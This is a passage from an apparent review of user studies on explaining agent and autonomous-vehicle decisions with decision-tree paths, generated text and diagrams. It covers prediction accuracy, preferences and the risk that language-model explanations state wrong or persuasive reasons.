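### Errors that the path can't prevent

A written explanation can't be more accurate than the tree path it describes. Zhang and colleagues' trees chose the same action as the agent in 75% of cases in the red-ball task, 78% in Pacman, and 83% to 100% in the rescue mission. Their program explains an action only if the tree chose the same one. This prevents explanations of the wrong action but leaves about a quarter of the actions in the red-ball task unexplained.

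A surrogate tree can choose the same action as the system for a different reason. Suppose again that a car stops for sirens but its surrogate tree tests for flashing lights. A language model that receives this path will write a clear and convincing explanation that the car stopped because of the lights. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues use makes this more likely, because it describes the listed features as "directly related to why the agent chose its action". That is true when the tree controls the agent, but may be false when the tree is a surrogate.

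A program could catch some of the language model's own errors by comparing each fact in its text with the path and the recorded situation. At the crossing, it could flag "ambulance" because the data contain only "emergency vehicle". It couldn't check the goal this way, since neither the path nor the data contain one. Today's better language models probably invent fewer facts than GPT-4 did, but they can't infer the agent's real reason from a path that doesn't contain it.

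A language model also needs meaningful features to explain a path. Qian and colleagues used a neural network to compress each frame of MsPacman into 16 unnamed features. One path in their tree chooses action 7 when feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. They used a language model to write explanations of such trees, but this path contains no information about ghosts or pellets, so any mention of them in an explanation would have to come from somewhere else. They list giving the features a meaning as future work.

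### Do explanations help people predict the system?

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanations on 29 people, most of them university students. Participants watched part of a rescue mission and predicted the agent's next move. They then read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation came from a language model given the path, a language model given samples, a template that listed the path's conditions, or a human expert.

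Participants predicted significantly better with the language model's path explanations than with samples, the template or no explanation. The odds ratios for these three comparisons were 14.2, 18.1 and 4.0, but the main text and the appendix disagree about which ratio belongs to which comparison. An odds ratio of 4 would raise a 50% success rate to 80%, and a ratio of 14 would raise it to 93%. The study was small, so these estimates are rough. For the ratio of 4.0, the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 11.

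Path explanations and the expert's explanations did not differ significantly. That is weak evidence that they are equally good, because a participant predicted correctly with one type of explanation and incorrectly with the other in only 16 cases.

The test is also too narrow to show whether participants understood the agent, because the instructions asked them to predict its next move from the explanation. If participants read that the engineer is heading for rubble two rooms to the east, they can answer "east" without learning anything about the engineer's general strategy. A test with new situations and no explanation on the screen would show whether they had learned the strategy.

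Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, explained a whole policy instead of one action. They recruited 231 people online and showed them a simulated car on a three-lane highway. A decision tree with at most three tests per path controlled the car, so the explanations were correct by construction. Each participant received the same policy in one of four forms:

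- a drawing of the tree
- a paragraph that a program generated from the tree
- a simplified version of that text with indentation
- a program made of if-else statements

Participants watched four short videos and chose the car's next sequence of actions from five options, first without the explanation and then with it. They also rated their confidence from 0.2 to 1. A correct answer earned points equal to the confidence rating, and a wrong answer lost that many. The improvement was the total score with the explanation minus the total without it. For example, someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with 0.8 gained 0.8 − (−0.6) = 1.4 points on that question.

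People who saw the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people who read the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people who read the generated paragraph. On the confidence-weighted score, people who saw the tree scored 2.5 points higher than those who read the simplified text, and people who saw the if-else program scored 1.4 points higher than those who read the simplified text.

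Zhang and colleagues' participants, by contrast, did well with text, perhaps because the two studies used it for different purposes. Tambwekar and Gombolay's text contained every branch of a small tree, so readers had to find the right one, which is easier in a drawing. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the language model started with one long path and picked out the few conditions that mattered. Neither study compared a language model's text with a drawing of the same tree. A reasonable guess is that a drawing works better for a small policy, and text with only the important conditions works better for one action on a long path.

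Tambwekar and Gombolay also report that participants with little computer science experience had better relative scores with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. The tree probably still had an advantage for people without experience, but a smaller one. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience, so the tree's overall advantage would be hard to explain if it had harmed everyone else.

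Qian and colleagues tested a more basic skill. They showed 50 people a decision tree and four situations from MsPacman, asked them to work out which action the tree would choose, and recorded their accuracy, response time and trust. A correct answer shows that someone can follow a path, even one made up of unnamed features and thresholds, but not that they understand the game or could predict what the neural network would do where it disagrees with the tree.

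### What people like

Participants in Tambwekar and Gombolay's study also rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, although they predicted the car's actions less accurately with the text. They found both kinds of text and the tree easier to use than the if-else program. Trust did not differ significantly among the four forms.

The car's performance affected some of these opinions. Before the task, participants in half of the conditions watched a video of the car reaching a finish line, and the rest watched it crash. The same policy controlled the car in both videos. Participants who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the system, but they were no worse at using the explanation to predict its behaviour. So a low rating can reflect the behaviour a person has just seen as well as the explanation.

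In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants preferred the language model's path explanations to the template. They liked explanations from samples about as much as the path explanations, even though those from samples led to far worse predictions. In interviews, some participants said an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy, but they still liked it at least as much as the alternative because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants preferred the human expert's explanations to the path explanations, although they predicted about equally well with both.

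Chiyah Garcia and colleagues asked people how much the explanations improved their understanding, but did not measure predictions or direct preferences. The 21 participants all worked with software for underwater vehicles, already rated their knowledge highly, and watched three videos of missions in which an operator questioned the vehicle through a chat window. Seven people saw several detailed reasons, seven saw one detailed reason, and seven saw several brief ones. The brief reasons came from the upper layer of the researchers' tree and the detailed ones from its leaves.

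| Average rating | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how the vehicles work (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what they were doing (1–7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Worth reading (1–7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust | 76.7% | 68.4% | 72.0% |

Several brief reasons did significantly better on both questions about understanding. The differences in trust and in whether the explanations were worth reading were not significant. No group saw a single brief reason, because the researchers thought it would leave out too much. By the third video, the group with one detailed reason gave the highest rating for understanding how the vehicles work, so its disadvantage may shrink with practice.

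Chiyah Garcia and colleagues discuss an earlier study of song recommendations, which found that people understood the system best when explanations were complete and detailed. Those participants needed no special knowledge. An expert already knows why an underwater vehicle needs a GPS fix, so extra detail takes time to read and adds little. The results therefore support brief reasons for experienced operators, but not necessarily for passengers in a car.

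For *EUCA* (2021), Jin, Fan and colleagues interviewed 32 adults without technical knowledge in the Vancouver area for about an hour each. Participants considered four uses of AI: estimating a house price, predicting diabetes, driving a car and recognising birds. They then chose and ranked cards that showed 12 kinds of information, including decision trees and written rules. The content of the cards was made up, and nobody had to predict what a real system would do.

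Some participants called the tree the most logical form and said it showed the process behind a decision. It helped them see the difference between similar birds, or what they could change about a house to raise its price. Others found even a tree with two features confusing. One said a tree would be harder to explain to family members, and another wouldn't use one for that.

Participants found written rules more like a human explanation, but this advantage faded quickly as the rules got longer. Some people also thought the rules were instructions that humans had given the AI, when the rules were meant to describe how it made decisions.

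Many participants looked only for the branch that applied to their case. Jin and colleagues therefore suggest highlighting that branch and hiding the deeper parts of the tree until someone asks for them. At the crossing, a passenger would see the highlighted path from "no path conflict" through "emergency vehicle" to "stop", with the other branches still available.

These complaints don't necessarily contradict the good predictions in the highway study, where most participants also had no experience with computer science. The interviews recorded first impressions of a card, whereas the highway study made people use the tree, and someone can dislike a diagram and still get the right answer from it. People can also accept an explanation that misleads them, as when law students trusted a biased model after reading an explanation that left out race and gender.

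Making the text more convincing doesn't solve this problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment on classification tasks in which researchers varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were. None of the versions meaningfully improved people's decisions compared with seeing the AI's prediction alone. Further analysis suggested that more persuasive explanations may slow people down and make it harder for them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

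Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they asked participants to mark false statements in the explanations. The statements they marked had no significant relationship to the ones that were false. The system therefore can't rely on passengers to notice when a language model has added something to the path, and has to check the text before showing it.
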